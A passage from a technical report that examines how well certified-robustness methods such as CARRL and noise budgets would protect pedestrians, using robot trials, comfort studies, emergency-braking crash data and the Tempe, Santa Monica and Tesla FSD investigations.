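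These success rates are not guarantees, unlike a certified bound, which would hold against every attack within the limit. IGCARL's success rate rose from 74.5% to 87.2% when the limit on changes to each input rose from 0.03 to 0.05. The same policy cannot do better against the strongest attacker at the higher limit, because that attacker can also use any change allowed at the lower one. Either the attacks were not the strongest possible, or the policies differed between tests.

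Fan and colleagues also tested random noise, which is closer to ordinary sensor error. But they measured only how much the noise changed the car's actions, not how often it caused a collision. The simulation had no pedestrians.

### What the CARRL simulations leave out

The pedestrian tests never included velocity error. The cart-and-pole test did, but it used the same error limit for all four inputs: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A limit of 0.1 allows an error of 10 cm in the cart's position and 5.7 degrees in the pole's angle, almost half the 12-degree tilt that ends a trial. The simulations therefore barely tested CARRL's ability to use a suitable limit for each kind of input.

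The robot also could not change its speed. Slowing down might let a pedestrian pass without a long detour, but it would not prevent every collision. *TASC* (2026) simulated service robots in crowds. With ten pedestrians, the robot was moving at less than 0.2 m/s in 38% of its collisions, and the pedestrian was approaching faster than the robot in 78%. In most collisions, people walked into a robot they had seen. The result partly reflects how weakly the simulated pedestrians gave way.

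CARRL was tested with only one other agent, so its tests cannot show how its caution would grow in a crowd. *TASC* quotes results for another method, MODSRL, which ran out of time in 12.8% of trips with 10 pedestrians and 38.2% with 15 in a randomly arranged environment. CARRL would have the additional difficulty that its deduction for uncertainty adds up across inputs, and 15 people with uncertain positions would contribute 30 uncertain numbers. The crowd simulations of Yao and colleagues and of CoCoNav used limits on forecast error instead of certified Q-values, so they do not show how CARRL would behave in a crowd either.

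In the CARRL pedestrian tests, the observation vector also included the other agent at every step. The agent never appeared late or disappeared partway through an encounter, as a real pedestrian might when a detector fails or a parked van blocks the view.

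## Trials with physical robots and people

Nobody appears to have published a test of CARRL on a physical robot. Lütjens and colleagues evaluated it only in simulation, as did Everett, Lütjens and How. The nearest evidence comes from Everett, Chen and How, who ran a learned policy without certified bounds on a ground robot among pedestrians and on four small drones. The ground robot coped with cheap onboard sensors and with people who behaved unlike any agent in its training. Those trials cannot show whether certification would have made the robot safer.

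Three projects from autumn 2026 tested other methods near people. *UCON* (Sun, Lin et al., 2026) widened the region around each person according to the tracker's uncertainty. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) tested a planner and a safety filter on a delivery robot. *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (Gao, Pang et al., 2026) derived a collision-avoidance guarantee and tested its controller among six pedestrians.

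| Trial | Sensors | People and runs | Robot's speed | Allowance for error | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derajić, planner | Onboard lidar and stereo cameras | 1 or 2 people crossing; 10 runs | Up to 0.5 m/s | One predicted path per person, no error limits | 10 successes | Three planners with 7, 7 and 4 successes in 10 runs each |
| Derajić, safety filter | Onboard lidar and stereo cameras | 1 or 2 people crossing; 10 runs | Not stated | Radii 5 cm larger in training | No collisions | None |
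| Sun and colleagues | Onboard lidar | 4 volunteers blocking the robot; number of runs not stated | Not stated | Two standard deviations along the person's path | No collision reported | None |
| Gao and colleagues | External motion capture | 6 pedestrians; 1 run reported | About 0.5 m/s | None for sensor noise | No collision | None |

### People crossing in front of a delivery robot

A robot can have free space ahead and still be unable to avoid a collision. Suppose it drives at 1 m/s towards a wall, brakes at 0.5 m/s² and has no room to turn. It needs 1 m to stop, so a gap of 0.8 m is too short. Reachability analysis gives each state a value, which is the smallest clearance the robot will have if it acts as well as possible from then on. Here the value is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 m, and a negative value means a collision is unavoidable.

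These values take too long to compute while driving, so Derajić trained neural networks to predict them. Each network predicts a non-negative amount to subtract from the current clearance. The network therefore never labels a state as safe if the robot would overlap a detected person, however poor its prediction. It can still subtract too little and miss a collision that has become unavoidable. In simulated checks of the network used for the safety filter, 0.16% of the states it labelled safe led to a violation.

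The planner in the first trial predicted each person's path one second ahead and replanned 20 times a second. It usually slowed down and let the person pass, straying 4 cm from its straight path on average and finishing in 12.8 seconds. A planner that avoided velocities leading to a collision strayed 19 cm and took 14.7 seconds.

The safety filter takes commands from an ordinary planner that drives towards the goal and ignores people, and changes them as little as necessary to keep the predicted value positive. In each of the ten runs, one or two people deliberately crossed the robot's path, and the robot avoided them all. But in the run that Derajić describes in detail, the value dipped slightly below zero as people passed.

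Derajić lists several possible causes: the wheels slip in turns, the motors do not follow commands instantly, the pedestrian estimates are noisy and late, and each command stays fixed until the next calculation. To compensate, Derajić enlarged the robot's and pedestrian's radii by 5 cm each in training. This adds 10 cm to the required distance between their centres, which a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers in 0.07 seconds. The sidewalk budget earlier in this report included 53 cm forward and 21 cm sideways for sensor error and delay alone. The ten runs do not prove that 10 cm covered every error, because many errors make a person appear closer than they are.

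### Volunteers who blocked the robot

Sun and colleagues surround each person with a sector that points in their walking direction. Its radius is

R = h|v| + kσ + r/2 + s

where |v| is the person's speed, σ the tracker's standard deviation for position along the walking direction, r the size of the person's bounding box and s a fixed safety distance. With the published settings of h = 0.02 and k = 2, a person walking at 1.4 m/s with a σ of 5 cm gets an extra 13 cm. If σ rises to 15 cm, the extra distance grows to 33 cm.

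This resembles an adaptive noise budget, but the planner only penalizes entering the sector and weighs that penalty against smoothness and travel time. It may enter the sector if the alternatives score worse, so the method offers no formal guarantee. The printed penalty formula also appears to have a sign error, because it penalizes being beside or behind a person about twice as much as being directly in front of them.

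In the trial, four volunteers from outside the project moved at the same time and deliberately got in the robot's way. The robot found a collision-free path around them. The researchers tested the effect of the uncertainty allowance only in simulation, where the full method planned collision-free paths in 125 of 150 runs, compared with 109 for a version without the allowance.

In a separate 243-second test with three real pedestrians, the tracker confused one moving object with another 3 times, compared with 16 and 17 times for two earlier systems. Such confusion can make the estimated velocity badly wrong. The tracker still had a miss rate of 4.2%, and a missed person gets no sector.

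### Six pedestrians and a motion-capture system

Gao and colleagues offer the strongest guarantee of the three projects. Their controller predicts the position of the robot relative to each pedestrian as

p(t) = p₀ + v₀t + ½at²

where p₀, v₀ and a are the relative position, velocity and acceleration. A collision occurs if the length of p(t) falls to the sum of the two radii. For each pedestrian, the controller draws a line through the space of possible accelerations so that every choice on one side avoids contact. It then picks the acceleration closest to the one it wants that lies on the safe side of every line.

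The proof assumes exact measurements, and a small error can invalidate it. Suppose a robot and a person are 2 m apart and approaching head-on at a relative speed of 2 m/s. Any relative deceleration above 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m/s² prevents contact, so the controller could certify 1.1 m/s². If the person is actually 30 cm closer than measured, avoiding contact takes about 1.18 m/s², and the certified command leads to a collision. Gao and colleagues leave sensor noise to future work.

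The trial largely avoided the problem of sensor noise because a motion-capture system measured everyone's position 100 times a second. A central computer sent commands to the robot over Wi-Fi. The robot kept moving at about 0.5 m/s and reached its goal. At the closest pass, its centre was 0.72 m from the pedestrian's, only 12 cm more than the contact distance. The run shows that the controller can steer a real robot through a small crowd when it knows where people are. With onboard sensors, a 12 cm error in the wrong direction could have closed that gap.

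### How hardware breaks the premises

Sampled control does little harm by itself at these update rates. Gao's controller issues 30 commands a second. If someone starts to accelerate at 3 m/s² just after a command, they are less than 2 mm from their predicted position at the next one. Delay is more serious because the position error grows with the square of the delay. After 0.2 seconds, the same person is 6 cm from their predicted position and their velocity has changed by 0.6 m/s.

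Wheel slip affects the robot's own path. If a robot commands a 30-degree turn but slips and turns only 27 degrees, it will be about 10 cm off its intended path after driving 2 m. CARRL's budget would not cover this either, because slip is not an observation error.

There may also be no command that satisfies the safety condition. In that case, both Derajić's filter and Gao's controller relax the condition and penalize violations. This keeps the robot under control, but the guarantee no longer holds when the situation is most difficult. Even when Gao's controller finds a certified acceleration, the proof does not ensure that one will exist at the next step if the pedestrian changes course.

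### What a run of successes can show

If the true collision rate is p, the chance of no collisions in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the runs leave plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a collision | Highest plausible collision rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten collision-free runs with Derajić's filter are therefore compatible with a collision rate of one in four encounters, and Gao's single run is compatible with almost any rate.

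Comparing a planner with a baseline helps, but ten runs per method can still reveal only large differences. Derajić's planner succeeded in all ten runs, and the two best alternatives succeeded in seven each. If Derajić's planner and one of these alternatives were equally reliable, and three of their 20 runs failed, there would be an 11% chance that all three failures were the alternative's. The weakest planner failed six times, and the same calculation gives 0.5%, so chance is a poor explanation for that difference.

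The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Ten crossings by the same person in the same light provide less evidence than ten encounters with different people in different places. If people step aside for the robot, the collision rate depends on their skill at avoiding collisions as well as the robot's.

### How people experience clearance and speed

A robot can avoid every collision and still make people uncomfortable. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, 32 people walked towards a robot in a hallway 3.2 m wide and used a five-point scale to rate how it passed them. The researchers analysed 477 passes. Two automatic controllers used simulated forces to move the robot away from people, one based mainly on distance and the other on the time left before a collision. In the remaining runs, human operators steered the robot at a fixed speed, although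 the participants believed every run was automatic.

The researchers calculated the time to collision by dividing the distance between the robot and the person by their closing speed.

| Control | Closest distance (mean) | Shortest time to collision (mean) | Comfort (median) | Smoothness (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, distance-based | 0.73 m | 0.58 s | 3 | 4 |
| Automatic, time-based | 0.99 m | 1.01 s | 4 | 4 |
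| Human, 1.4 m/s | 0.95 m | 0.71 s | 4 | 5 |
| Human, 2.8 m/s | 1.02 m | 0.53 s | 4 | 5 |

People preferred the time-based controller to the distance-based one. The time-based controller stayed further from people and also drove more slowly near them, so the comparison does not show how much each difference mattered. Distance alone does not explain the ratings, because the human operator at 1.4 m/s passed at about the same distance as the time-based controller and left less time, but received higher comfort ratings overall, although the medians were equal.

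The researchers attribute this to smoothness, which participants rated higher for both human-controlled speeds. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary smoothness separately, and the difference in comfort was only just statistically significant. The participants were mostly young, and many already knew and trusted mobile robots. The fixed speed was also artificial, because operators in pilot tests often slowed down near people.

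Neither automatic controller hit anyone in its roughly 160 passes. If the passes were independent, the upper limit on each controller's collision rate would be 1.9%. But each person made five passes per controller, and if those five always turned out alike, the data would be equivalent to only 32 independent passes and the limit would be 9%.

### Would a larger budget make the robot easier to walk around?

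None of these experiments varied the noise budget alone, so we have to infer the answer from the budget's likely effects on clearance, speed and smoothness.

A moderate budget would probably help a robot that passes too close to people. The same comfort study cites a dataset in which human drivers passed people at an average of 1.06 m when driving considerately and 0.56 m when driving inconsiderately. Most people would probably welcome a budget that moved a robot from 0.56 m towards 1.06 m.

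Slowing down can increase the time to collision more than extra distance does. At a distance of 1 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s, the time to collision is 0.5 seconds. Another 30 cm of clearance raises it to 0.65 seconds, while halving the closing speed raises it to 1 second. The version of CARRL in the simulations could only turn, so a larger budget made it take a wider path. Slowing may also be efficient, since Derajić's planner had the shortest average travel time and small detours.

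In an outdoor run among several pedestrians, the time-based robot stopped, backed up slightly and adjusted its position before continuing, while the distance-based robot steered around people and kept moving. The researchers did not collect ratings outdoors, so it is unclear whether pedestrians found the hesitation considerate or confusing. A budget that changes abruptly could cause similar interruptions by making CARRL switch between headings, and judging by the hallway ratings, people would probably notice the less smooth motion.

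Space also limits how much a larger budget can help. Suppose a person walks down the middle of the 3.2 m hallway, and the person and the robot each have a radius of 0.3 m. Even if the robot touches the wall, their centres can be at most 1.3 m apart. To keep a true distance of 1 m despite a sideways error of 21 cm, the robot must aim for 1.21 m, which just fits. With the 42 cm limit for darkness, it would need 1.42 m, so it would have to accept a smaller clearance or wait for the person to step aside.

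## Road-vehicle tests and crash records in darkness and at blind spots

Cars on public roads encounter far more pedestrians than the robots in the previous section do, including people in darkness and people who step out from behind other vehicles. The records of these encounters contain much less information about what the sensors measured, but they can still show what kind of failure led to a crash.

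A noise budget covers only errors of limited size. A car can also hit someone because its sensors missed them or detected them late, because its software predicted the wrong path, or because it could not brake hard enough in the distance left.

### Crash rates by day and night

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver does not react. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, studied how well pedestrian AEB works in ordinary traffic. Its study, *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (Cicchino, 2022), compared cars with and without pedestrian AEB, using models on which it was optional.

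To measure the effect, the study counted police-reported pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle per year and also compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system cannot affect. Suppose two groups of cars each have 100 crashes of the unaffected type, but one group has 40 pedestrian crashes and the other has 30. The second group then has a 25% lower pedestrian crash risk, even if the owners in the two groups drive different amounts.

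Cars with the system had 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 29% to 30% fewer that caused injuries. The study found no evidence of a benefit in the dark without street lighting, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. For daylight and lit roads alone, IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022) gives a reduction of 32% to 33%. (HLDI is the Highway Loss Data Institute, the insurers' data organisation.)

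This was not a randomised experiment, and people who pay for an optional safety feature may also be more careful around pedestrians. But extra care would not easily explain why the benefit disappeared on unlit roads.

More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes in the US happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). If automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevented a third of pedestrian deaths in all other conditions but none on unlit roads at night, it would prevent less than 22% of pedestrian deaths overall.

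Crash rates do not show why the system fails in the dark. Poor light could increase the position error, but late detection usually matters more. A car travelling at 40 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 10 m to stop. If a position error makes it start braking 0.5 m too late, it reaches the pedestrian at 9 km/h. If it detects the pedestrian half a second too late, it reaches them at 29 km/h.

A track test can separate detection from braking by changing only how visible the pedestrian is. If a car stops for a mannequin in one outfit but hits it in another, the problem is detection rather than the brakes. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested three 2023 models, the Mazda CX-5, Honda CR-V and Subaru Forester. Each car approached at 40 km/h while an adult-sized mannequin crossed the road, and they varied the mannequin's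 clothing and the road lighting.

### A federal standard for braking in the dark

In May 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on almost all new cars and light trucks. As National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains, vehicles must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake automatically at speeds up to 45 mph. The tests also include a pedestrian who crosses from behind an obstruction. NHTSA corrected an error in that scenario in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (November 2024).

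The pedestrian tests check whether the car avoids contact, not how accurately it measures the pedestrian's position. A car can pass with a position error of a metre if it brakes early enough, or fail with an accurate estimate if it brakes too late. An engineer therefore cannot use a pass to set the limits in a noise budget.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking requirements from September 2029 to September 2031 for major manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The existing deadlines apply unless NHTSA completes the rulemaking (Jacob, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*), though FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* presents the change as decided.

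NHTSA based its proposed two-year delay partly on preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. The tests suggest that low light remained a weakness in cars built several years after those in Cicchino's study, although track tests and crash rates measure different things.

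The main carmakers' association sued to block the standard in early 2025, arguing that it was practically impossible to meet with available technology. The case was still pending when NHTSA made its proposal, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The association's head, John Bozzella, also warned that the standard would make cars brake unpredictably.

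That warning concerns conservatism, which can be more dangerous on a road than on a sidewalk. A robot with too large a noise budget takes a detour, but a car that brakes hard unnecessarily may be hit from behind. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truck drivers have told regulators their emergency brakes were triggered by shadows from overpasses. In the next case, a developer's attempt to prevent false alarms delayed braking for a real pedestrian.

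### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed what the software had detected and predicted. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

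| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
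| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path |

Radar detected the pedestrian when the SUV was roughly 110 m away and travelling at 44 mph, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. She becomes visible in the forward-camera recordings only about two seconds before impact. The street had lighting, and investigators who visited at the same hour found visibility considerably better than one of those recordings suggested.

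The software failed to predict where she was going. Whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's tracking history, which it needed to estimate a path, and relied on a typical goal for the new class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane, while it gave an object classed as "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

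If she was walking at 1.4 m/s, treating her as stationary was a velocity error of 1.4 m/s, eight times the sideways limit of 0.17 m/s in this report's sidewalk budget. The precaution suggested earlier for lost tracks, a limit on velocity error of at least walking speed, could have covered the error. She could walk about 7 m in 5.2 seconds, so a planner using that limit could have treated her as a possible obstacle early on. It would also have slowed for many roadside objects that were not going to move.

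The mistaken forecast that she would travel along the left lane came from an assumption about how vehicles and bicycles behave, so a limit on sensor error would not have covered it.

The SUV could still have stopped in time if the software had braked 2.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 50 m away. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and change the deceleration by at most 5 m/s³. Within both limits, the SUV needed about 42 m to stop. By the time the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 m remained.

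The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. When it ended, braking within the permitted limit could no longer prevent a collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

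Removing only the pause would have made little difference to the impact speed. If the SUV had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within both limits, it would have reached the point of impact at about 35 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² immediately, without the limit on how fast the deceleration could build up, would have reduced that speed to about 17 mph. These estimates ignore any mechanical delay in the brakes.

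Slowing down would also have given her time to leave the SUV's path. Volvo's own AEB was inactive because it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the AEB's response to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The SUV avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it does not show that the AEB would have detected her that night.

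Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassification and to brake as hard as permitted even when a collision was unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. The failures in the timeline explain why the software did not prevent the crash, but they are only part of NTSB's explanation for it.

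### Santa Monica, 2026

On the clear morning of January 23, 2026, a Waymo vehicle with nobody inside struck a 9-year-old girl on a dry road near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo vehicle was travelling at 17 mph. The girl reported minor injuries.

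NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), written five days after the crash, describes the SUV as double-parked. NTSB's later account, which draws on video, places the SUV in the queue. A map of permanent obstructions would not include a blind spot like this, so the vehicle would have to detect the blind spot from the queue.

Waymo's software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company's crash report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), also describes hard braking and lists a speed of 6 mph. If these accounts are right, the main problem was that the car had too little distance left to brake.

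At a slightly lower speed, the vehicle might have stopped before reaching her. At constant deceleration, braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. With the same braking and distance available, a vehicle travelling at 15 mph would have stopped just before reaching her. It would also have travelled less far before the brakes took effect.

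The vehicle was within the 25 mph speed limit at the crash site, but a 15 mph school zone ended only about 40 feet before the site. NHTSA is investigating whether the vehicle showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, and whether it kept to posted limits. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned this investigation on November 9, 2026, without reporting an outcome.

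Waymo estimates from its model that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The comparison supports the claim that Waymo's vehicle reacted quickly, but it does not address whether a careful driver would have approached the queue more slowly, which is closer to what NHTSA is asking.

A blind-spot speed limit like the one described earlier could have slowed the vehicle before the girl appeared, when no limit on position error could have helped.

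### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes under a human driver's supervision and relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it added software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether this warning system works.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in low-visibility conditions in October 2024, after four crash reports. In March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The fatal crash killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

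In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no warning until just before impact, or both. Tesla's replies to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The warning software has a similar purpose to the alert limit described earlier. If the software classifies glare as clear visibility, a budget that adapts to visibility would also be too small.

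Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's own analysis. NHTSA is examining six more incidents and believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2 letter to Tesla, uses "reduced visibility" to mean conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, such as fog or airborne dust. The letter notes that headlights may deal with darkness, and the investigation does not treat ordinary darkness as the main problem. The crashes under investigation therefore cannot explain why emergency braking showed no benefit on unlit roads.

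### Which failures could a budget have covered?

| Failure | Type | Could a noise budget have covered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking on unlit roads | Unknown | Only if the cause was a limited position or velocity error |
| Tempe: moving woman treated as stationary | Velocity error caused by lost tracking history | Yes, if the limit rose to walking speed |
| Tempe: path predicted along the left lane | Wrong prediction | No |
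| Tempe: late and restricted braking | Braking limit | No |
| Santa Monica: child emerged between vehicles | Late detection because of a blind spot, then a braking limit | No, but a lower approach speed might have prevented contact |
| Tesla: vehicle ahead lost or never detected | Missed detection | No |
| Tesla: poor visibility recognised late or not at all | Late or missed detection of the conditions | Not reliably, because the car could not tell when to widen the budget |

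The velocity error in Tempe is the only clear case for a noise budget, and even there the usual limit for sensor noise would have been far too small. To set a large enough limit, an engineer would have needed to anticipate that reclassification could erase an object's history. Keeping the history, as Uber later did, would have been more direct.

Smaller errors may still matter more than they appear to in the table. If a car misjudges someone's position by 30 cm and passes uncomfortably close, there is no collision to report. Even after a collision, investigators can identify a position error only if they have both the car's estimate and the true position. The NTSB's timeline for the Tempe crash gives classifications, predicted paths and speeds, but no position errors.

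Figures that would help set a budget are rarely public. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how far away its system can detect and classify objects, and how accurately it measures relative velocity, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla's answers could help set limits on velocity error for several rows of a condition-based budget, but NHTSA does not ask for position accuracy in this part of the letter.

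Those answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to complete its responses to eight other questions, including one about the individual crashes. The public may not see much of the material. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the investigation's page, and nearly all were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

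None of these vehicles is known to have used CARRL or any other certificate described in this report. Their crashes show hazards that a certified system would also face, but they provide no direct evidence of how well certification works on the road.
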